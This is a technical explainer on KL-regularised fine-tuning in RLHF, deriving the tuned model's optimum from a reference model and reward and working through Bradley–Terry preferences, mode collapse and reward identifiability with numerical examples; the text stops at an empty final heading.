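# Interpreting reward weights and base-to-tuned shifts in KL-regularised fine-tuning

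## Base models, preference data and the KL penalty

KL-regularised fine-tuning adapts a language model that has already learned to predict text. The developer trains the model to produce responses that earn a high numerical score, the reward, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. This training is the last stage of the classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that recipe, annotators compare responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer and supplies the reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert likens the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers learn it from preferences instead of finding it fixed in the world.

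Readers who have worked with regression will want to read the reward and the resulting model as they would a table of coefficients. To do that, they need to know some terms from probability and which model came from which.

### Probabilities, log-odds and nats

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set it out for the model GPT-2. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens:

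π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.09. For a response of several hundred tokens, this product is too small to work with easily, so researchers use its logarithm, called the log-probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which here is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Each token adds either zero or a negative amount, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

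The logarithms are natural ones, and their unit is the nat. Adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.39. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so logistic regression sets a weighted sum of features equal to the log-odds of an outcome.

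### What KL divergence measures

Take one response and subtract its log-probability under the reference model, the fixed model that anchors the penalty, from its log-probability under the tuned model. The result is the log ratio. KL divergence is the average log ratio over the responses that the tuned model generates:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one blunt and one hedged. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives the blunt one 0.8 and the hedged one 0.2. The log ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. Their average, weighted by the tuned model's probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats. This average is never negative, even though a single log ratio can be, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability.

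Swapping the roles of the two models gives a different number, 0.223 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one. If the tuned model dropped the hedged response altogether, the divergence would rise only to log 2, or 0.69 nats, but in the swapped order it would be infinite. The KL penalty in fine-tuning is therefore modest and finite when the tuned model abandons a response that the reference model would have given half the time, but infinite when it produces a response to which the reference model gives no probability.

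### The training pipeline

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses "base model" for a model that has been pretrained on a large body of text and not trained further. Such a model often does little more than continue the text it is given. For example, when an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

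*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT, in stages that later work has largely kept. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained to predict those answers token by token, on roughly 13,000 prompts.

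Next came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from supervised fine-tuned models. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and the researchers found that when they shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They put all pairs from one prompt into the same training step instead. (A statistician would raise the same point about standard errors.)

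To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the supervised model, removed the final layer that produces token scores, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response. They then trained the supervised model against that number with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The quantity they maximised, averaged over prompts and over responses from the model in training, was

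r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where r is the reward and π_SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model. The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence, so β, the KL coefficient, is the price in reward of one nat of divergence. The researchers charged it token by token, which comes to the same total because log-probabilities add up along a response. In the two-response example, suppose the blunt response scores 0.8 higher than the hedged one. Moving from an even split to 80/20 raises the average reward by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With β at 0.1 the move costs 0.019, and the objective strongly favours it. Jurafsky and Martin put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 for direct preference optimisation, a variant that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

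Ouyang and colleagues' standard version of InstructGPT also received updates that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, weighted by a coefficient γ. They added these updates because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The exact formula for the optimum of reward minus KL penalty does not cover this extra term, but it applies to the variant they call "PPO", in which γ is zero.

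Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the model within the range of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It was also part of the task in their style experiments, where annotators judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In the chapter on regularisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that models without such control can drift into repeated text or switch languages midway, and he calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF implementations as of 2026. He notes in *Lecture 10* that practice differs for training on rewards that a program can verify, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, so a model trained that way may have had a different penalty or none.

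Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen number of nats. Such a run has no single β, and anyone who later wants to convert its log ratios into rewards has to decide which value to use.

### Which model is the reference

Only the reinforcement-learning stage uses a reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier model. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training don't use one because they have no KL penalty. For InstructGPT, the reference was the supervised fine-tuned model, which had itself been trained from raw GPT-3.

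Small choices can separate the reference from the base, as in the earlier GPT-2 work. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues made the reference by fine-tuning GPT-2 on a collection of books and then dividing its logits by 0.7. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities, and dividing them by 0.7 makes likely tokens even more likely. For summarisation they skipped the books but still sharpened the probabilities, so that reference also differed slightly from the pretrained GPT-2.

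Usage in the field is loose on this point. Jurafsky and Martin write at one place of using preferences to fine-tune "the base model", while their diagram of the same step starts from an instruction-tuned one. For anyone measuring a shift, the difference is arithmetic:

log (tuned / base) = log (tuned / reference) + log (reference / base)

Suppose supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of a polite reply by 3 nats and reinforcement learning raised it by a further 0.5. The tuned model then differs from the base model by 3.5 nats, but the reward and its KL penalty account for only 0.5 of that. The other 3 come from imitating human demonstrations, so attributing the full 3.5 to the reward would overstate how strongly it favours politeness by a factor of seven.

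### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To learn a score from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used for contests between players. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, as Lambert does, gives

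P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Dividing the probability that y₁ wins by the probability that it loses leaves exp(r₁ − r₂). The difference in reward is therefore exactly the log-odds of the preference. If one response scores 0.8 more than the other, the odds in its favour are exp(0.8) = 2.23 to 1, and the probability is 2.23 / 3.23, or 69%. Whether the two rewards are 0.8 and 0 or 100.8 and 100 makes no difference.

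Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picks the response with the higher score and 1.17 if the annotator picks the other. A reward model that scored both responses in every pair equally would have a loss of 0.69 each time. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four responses, and the same method extends to this case by dividing the winner's exponentiated reward by the sum of all four exponentiated rewards. Ziegler and colleagues mistakenly omit the minus sign from their loss, and the August 2025 draft by Jurafsky and Martin mistakenly omits the logarithm from one version of the KL penalty.

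A difference of 0.8 seems fairly modest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent annotators judging a pair with this gap would agree only 57% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 73% agreement among the annotators who supplied their training data, which would imply a gap of about 1.6 if every pair had the same gap. Real gaps vary a great deal, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

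In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry model describes human annotators. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. A Gaussian distribution would instead give Thurstone's model, which is closely related. Under these assumptions, the natural unit of reward is the spread of annotators' disagreement, so a reward of 0.8 has no meaning apart from the people who made the comparisons.

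### A reward as a weighted sum

In a chess league each player meets many opponents, and the results are enough to estimate a strength for each. Preference data are much thinner. Sun and colleagues contrast a public arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons with ordinary reward modelling, where a given response typically appears in a single comparison. Nobody can estimate a separate score for every response from that. The remedy, which goes back to work by Springall in 1973, is to predict the score from properties of the response:

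r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + w_k f_k(x, y)

Each f is a measurable feature of a response, such as length, and each w is its weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference in their rewards, so the weights can be fitted by logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public preference dataset, a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The annotator chose the response "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected response was more enthusiastic and twice as long, at 22 words. If we count "may", "might" and "I think" as hedges, the rejected response has two and the chosen one has one. Only the chosen response mentions a drawback. For illustration, we can use invented weights of +0.02 per word,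 −0.42 per hedge and +0.60 for mentioning a drawback.

| Feature | Chosen minus rejected | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | −11 | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| Hedges | −1 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| Mentions a drawback | +1 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Difference in reward | | | +0.80 |

The total is again 0.8, so the predicted preference is again 69%. The weight on length is positive even though the shorter response won, because a feature's weight describes its effect when the other features in the model are held equal. A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out in the subtraction, so the comparison provides no information about its weight.

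### Three things called "weights"

In the garlic example, a weight is a coefficient on a named feature. Someone chose the feature and estimated its coefficient from the data. A social scientist would use the word "weight" in this sense.

Machine-learning engineers more often use "weights" to mean the parameters of a network. The reward model for InstructGPT had six billion of them. The two senses are closest in the last step of a reward model, where, as Lambert describes, a small linear layer turns the network's final internal vector into a single score. That score is a weighted sum, as in a regression, but its inputs are coordinates of a vector that training produced. These coordinates don't come with the labels, such as "hedging", that make a regression readable.

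Another kind of weight, the mixing weight, sets how much each score counts when a developer combines separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and brevity. Jurafsky and Martin describe datasets in which annotators rate aspects such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity from 0 to 4, and the response with the higher average wins. Averaging five aspects gives each a mixing weight of one fifth. The coefficients β and γ in InstructGPT's objective are also mixing weights, which set how much the penalty and the pretraining text count relative to the reward. People set these numbers by hand, so they reflect a developer's decision rather than an estimate of what annotators like. A large mixing weight can also be misleading, because an aspect on which every response scores 3 doesn't affect any choice.

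A reader who has a reward model and a tuned model usually wants to know what the reward model rewards and what tuning changed. Feature weights are the natural evidence for the first question, and log ratios between the tuned and reference models are the natural evidence for the second. If training reached the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, β times the log ratio would equal the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and one could answer either question from the other's evidence.

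## Deriving the tuned model from the base model and the reward

Take a single prompt and hold it fixed, so that the reward of a response y is simply r(y). The objective of KL-regularised fine-tuning is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over every possible response. The unknowns are the probabilities π(y), which must add up to one. The formula starts from the reference model, which need not be the raw base model.

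Finding the probabilities that make J as large as possible is an exercise in constrained maximisation, and it has an exact answer:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The tuned model's probability for each response is proportional to the response's reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z makes these products sum to one.

### The derivation

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the textbook route. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of one response, and set the result to zero:

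r(y) − β × (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) − λ = 0

The left side, apart from λ, is the net gain from putting a little more probability on y. At the best allocation this gain is the same for every response, because otherwise one could improve J by moving probability from one response to another. Rearranging gives

log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β

The last term does not depend on y, so after exponentiation it is the same factor for every response. Because the probabilities must sum to one, that factor is 1/Z. J is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this maximum is unique.

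A shorter proof avoids calculus and also gives the cost of missing the optimum. Write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two sums in J:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z × π*(y). Taking Z outside leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is constant, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result this way. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence from the target distribution π*. The divergence in the penalty is instead measured from the reference model.

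*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rearranges the identity to show that the best attainable J minus the actual J equals β times the divergence from the target distribution. When β is small, a small shortfall in J can therefore mean a large divergence. For example, if β is 0.05, a model that falls 0.05 short of the best attainable J is 1 nat away from the target.

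The proofs require β to be positive and Z to be finite. An upper bound on the reward is enough to keep Z finite. Applying the result to a real network also requires assuming that the network can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the global optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call these two assumptions working hypotheses in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Fan points out that PPO and related algorithms maximise approximations to J, so a tuned model may not reach π*.

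### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, which differ in whether they use a list and whether they hedge. The reward is a weighted sum, with weights of +0.8 for a list and −0.4 for hedging, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, direct | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| B: list, direct | 0.20 | +0.8 | 4.953 | 0.991 | 0.578 |
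| C: plain, hedged | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.449 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| D: list, hedged | 0.05 | +0.4 | 2.226 | 0.111 | 0.065 |

The products add up to Z = 1.714, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.08 to 0.462, and the tuned model is 0.385 nats from the reference model.

Response A has neither feature and a reward of zero, yet its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.292. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds a threshold of β log Z, which is 0.27 here. D's reward exceeds it despite the hedge. The sign of a single log ratio therefore shows whether a response's reward is above or below this threshold, which depends on everything else the reference model might have produced for that prompt.

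The example also shows why the optimum is a mixture. A model that always produced B would earn the highest possible reward, 0.8, but its divergence from the reference model would be log 5, or 1.61 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.805. Its J would therefore be −0.005, compared with 0.08 for the unchanged reference model and 0.269 for the optimum.

### Why a change in frequency is not a weight

Lists make up 25% of the reference model's responses and 64% of the tuned model's. The odds of a list rise 5.40-fold, from 1:3 to 1.80:1. Equating that factor with exp(weight/β) gives a weight of 0.84, but the true weight is 0.8, for which exp(weight/β) is 4.95.

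The discrepancy arises because 33% of plain responses in the reference model contain a hedge, compared with 20% of lists. The penalty on hedging therefore affects plain responses more, and some of their probability shifts to lists. The discrepancy disappears when hedging is held fixed. The odds of a list rise from 0.40 to 1.98 among direct responses and from 0.20 to 0.99 among hedged ones, a factor of 4.95 in both cases.

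The error is larger for hedging. The overall odds of hedging fall to 0.35 times their original value, which would suggest a weight of −0.52 when the true weight is −0.4. If the weight on hedging were zero, the share of hedged responses would still drop from 30% to 25%, because the reward on lists makes responses that seldom hedge more likely. Statisticians call this confounding by an omitted variable.

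How much a feature's frequency changes also depends on its frequency in the reference model. With a weight of 0.8, β of 0.5 and no correlation between features, the frequency of lists would rise from 25% to 62%, but if the reference model used them 95% of the time, it would rise only to 99%.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior.

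To make this literal, they introduce a yes-or-no variable called optimality and define the probability that a response y is optimal as exp(r(y)), with β set to 1 or absorbed into the reward. A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward may be positive. Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. J becomes a lower bound on the log-probability that a random response from the reference model is optimal, and training becomes variational inference, the standard technique for fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that is hard to sample from.

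The four responses break the rule about positive rewards, but subtracting 0.8 from every reward fixes this. It leaves the tuned probabilities unchanged because the constant cancels against Z. The values of exp(r/β) are then 0.20 for A, 1 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.45 for D. One could draw responses from the reference model and keep each with these probabilities. About 35% would be kept, and they would follow the tuned distribution exactly, without any training. Korbak and colleagues observe that filtering and other methods applied at generation time belong to the same family of inference problems. For them, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target from approximating it. A tuned model can perform badly because the reward defined a bad target or because training failed to approximate a good one, and these two faults need different fixes.

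The reward is a log-likelihood only because Korbak and colleagues define it as one; nobody observes the optimality variable. The absolute size of the four acceptance probabilities is arbitrary, since subtracting 1.8 instead of 0.8 from the rewards would make them all about seven times smaller without changing the posterior. Moreover, differences in Bradley–Terry reward give the log-odds of one response being preferred to another, not the log-probability of an event given one response. Fan more carefully calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

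Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the amount of data determines how far the posterior moves from the prior, but in fine-tuning the developer chooses β. If a tuned model puts 99% of its probability on one response, the evidence for that response may have been strong or β may have been small, and one cannot tell which from the probabilities alone.

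Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. At the optimum, such a relation is easy to derive when rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Reweighting by exp(r/β) then raises the average reward by exactly s × √(2 × KL). Even for the four responses, whose rewards are far from normally distributed, this formula predicts a gain of 0.36, close to the actual 0.38. But Bai and colleagues measured models in the middle of training, which the formula for the optimum does not cover.

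### Ratios, zeros and successive stages

Z is a sum over every possible response, and for a real language model nobody can compute it. Fortunately it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its analysis on this equation. If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and the ratio between the responses' probabilities is the same as in the reference model at any value of β. Suppose a program checks answers to a mathematics problem and awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference model produces one correct solution nine times as often as another, so will the tuned model. Lowering β shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones but leaves this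 nine-to-one ratio unchanged.

When two responses have different rewards, the equation gives the value of β at which the tuned model is equally likely to produce either. B has 0.8 more reward than A, while A is 2.5 times as likely under the reference model, so they are equally likely when β is 0.8 / log 2.5 = 0.87. Above that value the tuned model produces A more often, and below it B. C and D are almost equal in the table because their crossing point, 0.497, is close to the β of 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, one with more reward and the other with more reference probability. The formula gave a crossing point of 0.132, and in their runs the order reversed between 0.15 and 0.10.

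A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the tuned model, whatever finite reward it receives. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a high enough reward can usually make an improbable response likely. If one response is a million times less likely than another under the reference model, the two become equally likely under the tuned model only when the rarer one's reward is higher by β × 13.8. With β at 0.1, that gap is 1.38, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that annotators would choose the rarer response about 80% of the time.

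Only the quotient r/β enters the formula. Multiplying all rewards by ten and β by ten gives the same tuned model, so a β is small or large only relative to the spread of the rewards. As it shrinks, the distribution concentrates on whichever response has the highest reward:

| β | A | B | C | D | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |
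| 2 | 0.470 | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.578 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.385 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 1.579 |

At β = 0.1, the KL divergence is already close to its upper limit of 1.61 nats. The weights on lists and hedging are the same in every row.

Developers often tune a model in several rounds. If each round takes the previous model as its reference and reaches its own optimum, the exponential factors multiply, which means that their exponents add:

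π₂(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂)

The order of the rounds makes no difference. Two rounds on the same reward with β at 1 produce the same model as one round with β at 0.5. But reward weights from rounds with different β are not directly comparable. Suppose the first round rewards lists at +0.8 with β at 0.5, and the second penalises hedging at −0.4 with β at 0.1. The combined shift is +1.6 nats for a list and −4 for a hedge. From the shift alone, hedging would appear to matter two and a half times as much as lists, although its weight is half the size. If the second round uses the original model as its reference instead of the first round's result, the first reward has no effect on the optimum.

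### Why the optimum does not reproduce annotators' preferences

One might hope that if 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, a perfectly tuned model would produce it 60% of the time when choosing between the two. Xiao and colleagues show that it generally will not. With β at 1, the odds between two responses under the tuned model are the reference odds times the annotators' odds. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a share of 0.20. Then

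0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.27

The tuned model produces the majority's choice 27% of the time. It would do so 60% of the time only if the reference model had started at an even split. Better preference data would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with any other f-divergence (the broad family KL belongs to) does not fix the problem.

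Changing β does not solve the problem either. With β at 0.1, the same answer would appear 94% of the time. A β of 0.226 would produce 60%, but only for this pair, since a pair with different starting odds would need a different β.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference model is so lopsided that the minority view almost disappears. To see how common this might be, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's share for one response in the pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the shares implied by the reward model were spread over the whole range. They suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a response shrinks with every token. Sampling pairs of exact texts therefore gives only weak evidence about the balance of opinions, since a model can express an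 opinion in thousands of wordings, and one wording may be vastly less probable than another even when the opinions behind them are equally common.

Their remedy is to drop the reference model from the penalty and reward variety directly. They look for the penalty that makes the optimum equal exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), the shares that the preference model implies. This condition gives a differential equation whose solution is −log π(y), apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. Averaged over responses, this is the model's entropy, with a coefficient of exactly one. Under this objective the four responses would have probabilities of 0.19, 0.41, 0.12 and 0.28. D would rise from 5% to 28%, because its low initial probability would no longer reduce its share.

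All four responses in the example are sensible, but nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a penalty that ignores the reference model no longer prevents the tuned model from producing them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. They therefore compromised by applying the entropy term to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and the KL penalty to all others.

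With β at 1, this version cut the divergence between the tuned model's shares and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Both results measure agreement with the reward model, so neither shows a closer match to actual annotators. On Llama-2-7B, the standard method had hardly moved the model from its reference at that β, so it is a weak baseline. With β at 0.1, the best improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Responses also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254 in the main comparison.

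Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the split in annotators' answers only where those answers reflect opinion or taste. If 60% of annotators pick the right answer to a sum, a model that matched them would be wrong 40% of the time.

### An objective that specifies collapse

Researchers often notice that tuned models give less varied answers than their base models. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the objective is often a narrow distribution, so even perfect training would produce one. They call a solution diverse if all high-reward responses have high probability, and they identify two common settings in which the optimum is not diverse.

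The more familiar setting is a small β combined with unequal rewards. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally likely responses makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 10⁴³. No reward model is accurate enough to justify so large a preference based on a difference of 0.1. The other setting is equal rewards for all correct answers, as in the mathematics example, where lowering β does not make the rarer solution more likely relative to the common one.

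GX-Chen and colleagues show that the tuned distribution can still pile up on one peak when the direction of the KL penalty is reversed. This reversal is commonly suggested because fitting a distribution by the reversed divergence tends to cover all of its peaks. The reversed penalty has a different optimum, proportional to π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, so responses with equal reward still keep their reference ratio. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that the choice of training algorithm does not change these results.

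*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the maximisation of average reward itself. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the top-scoring responses, as Korbak and colleagues also note, and the KL term only counteracts this tendency. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's own probability of producing it, so that common outcomes receive less reward each time they appear.

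*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every response with a non-zero reference probability keeps a non-zero tuned probability. At β = 0.1 in the table above, all four responses keep non-zero probabilities, but B takes 99.5% of the output, which is still a collapse for a user who wants varied answers.

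It is less clear how far real models follow the theory. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to the variety of answers to general instructions. They contrast RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, whose optimum is the distribution of the training examples. In their experiments on survey answers and computer programs, the models' outputs initially had too little variety in some cases and too much in others, and training on more examples moved them towards the right level in both. More preference data cannot correct a KL-regularised objective in the same way, because its optimum is itself a narrower distribution. The reward may narrow it further if annotators prefer conventional text.

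GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards, using a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. They set a threshold for what counts as a good response and use the good response with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every good response y receives the anchor's reward plus β × log [π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(y)], which exactly offsets its lower reference probability. They report that this improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

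With a threshold of 0.4 in the four-response example, B and D both count as good. B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8. D's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8 + 0.5 × log 4 = 1.49, and B and D each have a probability of 0.38 at the optimum. Computing β times the log ratio would now recover the altered rewards. Among lists, hedging would appear to have a weight of +0.69, although the original reward penalises it by 0.4.

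## Establishing what preferences and tuned models can reveal about a reward

An analyst can estimate reward weights from annotators' comparisons or from the difference between a tuned model and its reference. With either kind of evidence, several different rewards fit equally well, which statisticians call partial identifiability. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not resolve this ambiguity.

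*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes to a reward that would leave the evidence unchanged. Whether these changes matter depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward that fits the evidence is good enough for training the same model again, provided all such rewards lead to that model. Claims about what annotators value, however, must be true of every reward that fits.

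### A constant for every prompt

Take a reward r(x, y) and add any quantity g(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ becomes

exp(r₁ + g) / [exp(r₁ + g) + exp(r₂ + g)] = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

The factor exp(g) cancels, so annotators would choose each response with the same probability. The tuned model also stays the same, because the constant cancels against Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves both results and calls two rewards equivalent when they differ only by such a term. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the cancellation also holds for rankings of several responses.

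The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 3 to a recipe and 1 to an answer about tenancy law. The gap of 2 is not evidence of what annotators prefer, because no annotator compared the recipe with the legal answer.

Developers therefore fix the constant by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt. The implicit reward, β times the log ratio, follows a different convention and equals r − β log Z. In the earlier example with four responses, β log Z is 0.27, so response B has a reward of 0.8 but an implicit reward of 0.53, and response A has a reward of 0 but an implicit reward of −0.27. If every possible response to another prompt earned 0.8, tuning would leave the model unchanged on that prompt, and every implicit reward there would be zero. Those responses would have the same reward as B but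 a different implicit reward. The gap between A and B is still 0.8, because they answer the same prompt and so have the same constant subtracted.

The topic of a prompt cancels out of every comparison, but a feature that combines prompt and response, such as hedging in answers to medical questions, can differ between the two responses in a pair and does have a weight.

Comparisons across prompts would remove most of this freedom, but ordinary preference data contain none. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues analyse, annotators can compare behaviour from different starting points, and only one overall constant remains undetermined.

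### Reward divided by β

Because the tuned model depends on the reward only through r/β, an analyst needs to know β to work out the size of a weight. The tuned and reference probabilities of the four responses give a shift of +1.6 nats for a list and −0.8 nats for a hedge, with the other feature held fixed. With β at 0.5, the weights are +0.8 and −0.4. If β were 0.1, they would be +0.16 and −0.08. In both cases a list adds twice as much reward as a hedge removes.

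The analyst also needs the reference model. Without it, any reward r fits the tuned model π, because fine-tuning with r would produce π from a reference proportional to π(y) × exp(−r(y)/β).

| Evidence | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, under the Bradley–Terry model | Reward differences within a prompt, relative to annotators' noise | Prompt constants; the size of the noise |
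| Tuned and reference models, β unknown | Reward differences within a prompt, divided by β | Prompt constants; the size of β |
| Tuned and reference models, β known | Reward differences within a prompt, in the units of the training reward | Prompt constants |

Both rows on tuned models assume that training reached the optimum. Under that assumption, an analyst who also has the reward model can work out a missing β. If two responses differ by 0.8 in reward and by 1.6 in log ratio, β must be 0.5.

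### Taste and noise in a logistic coefficient

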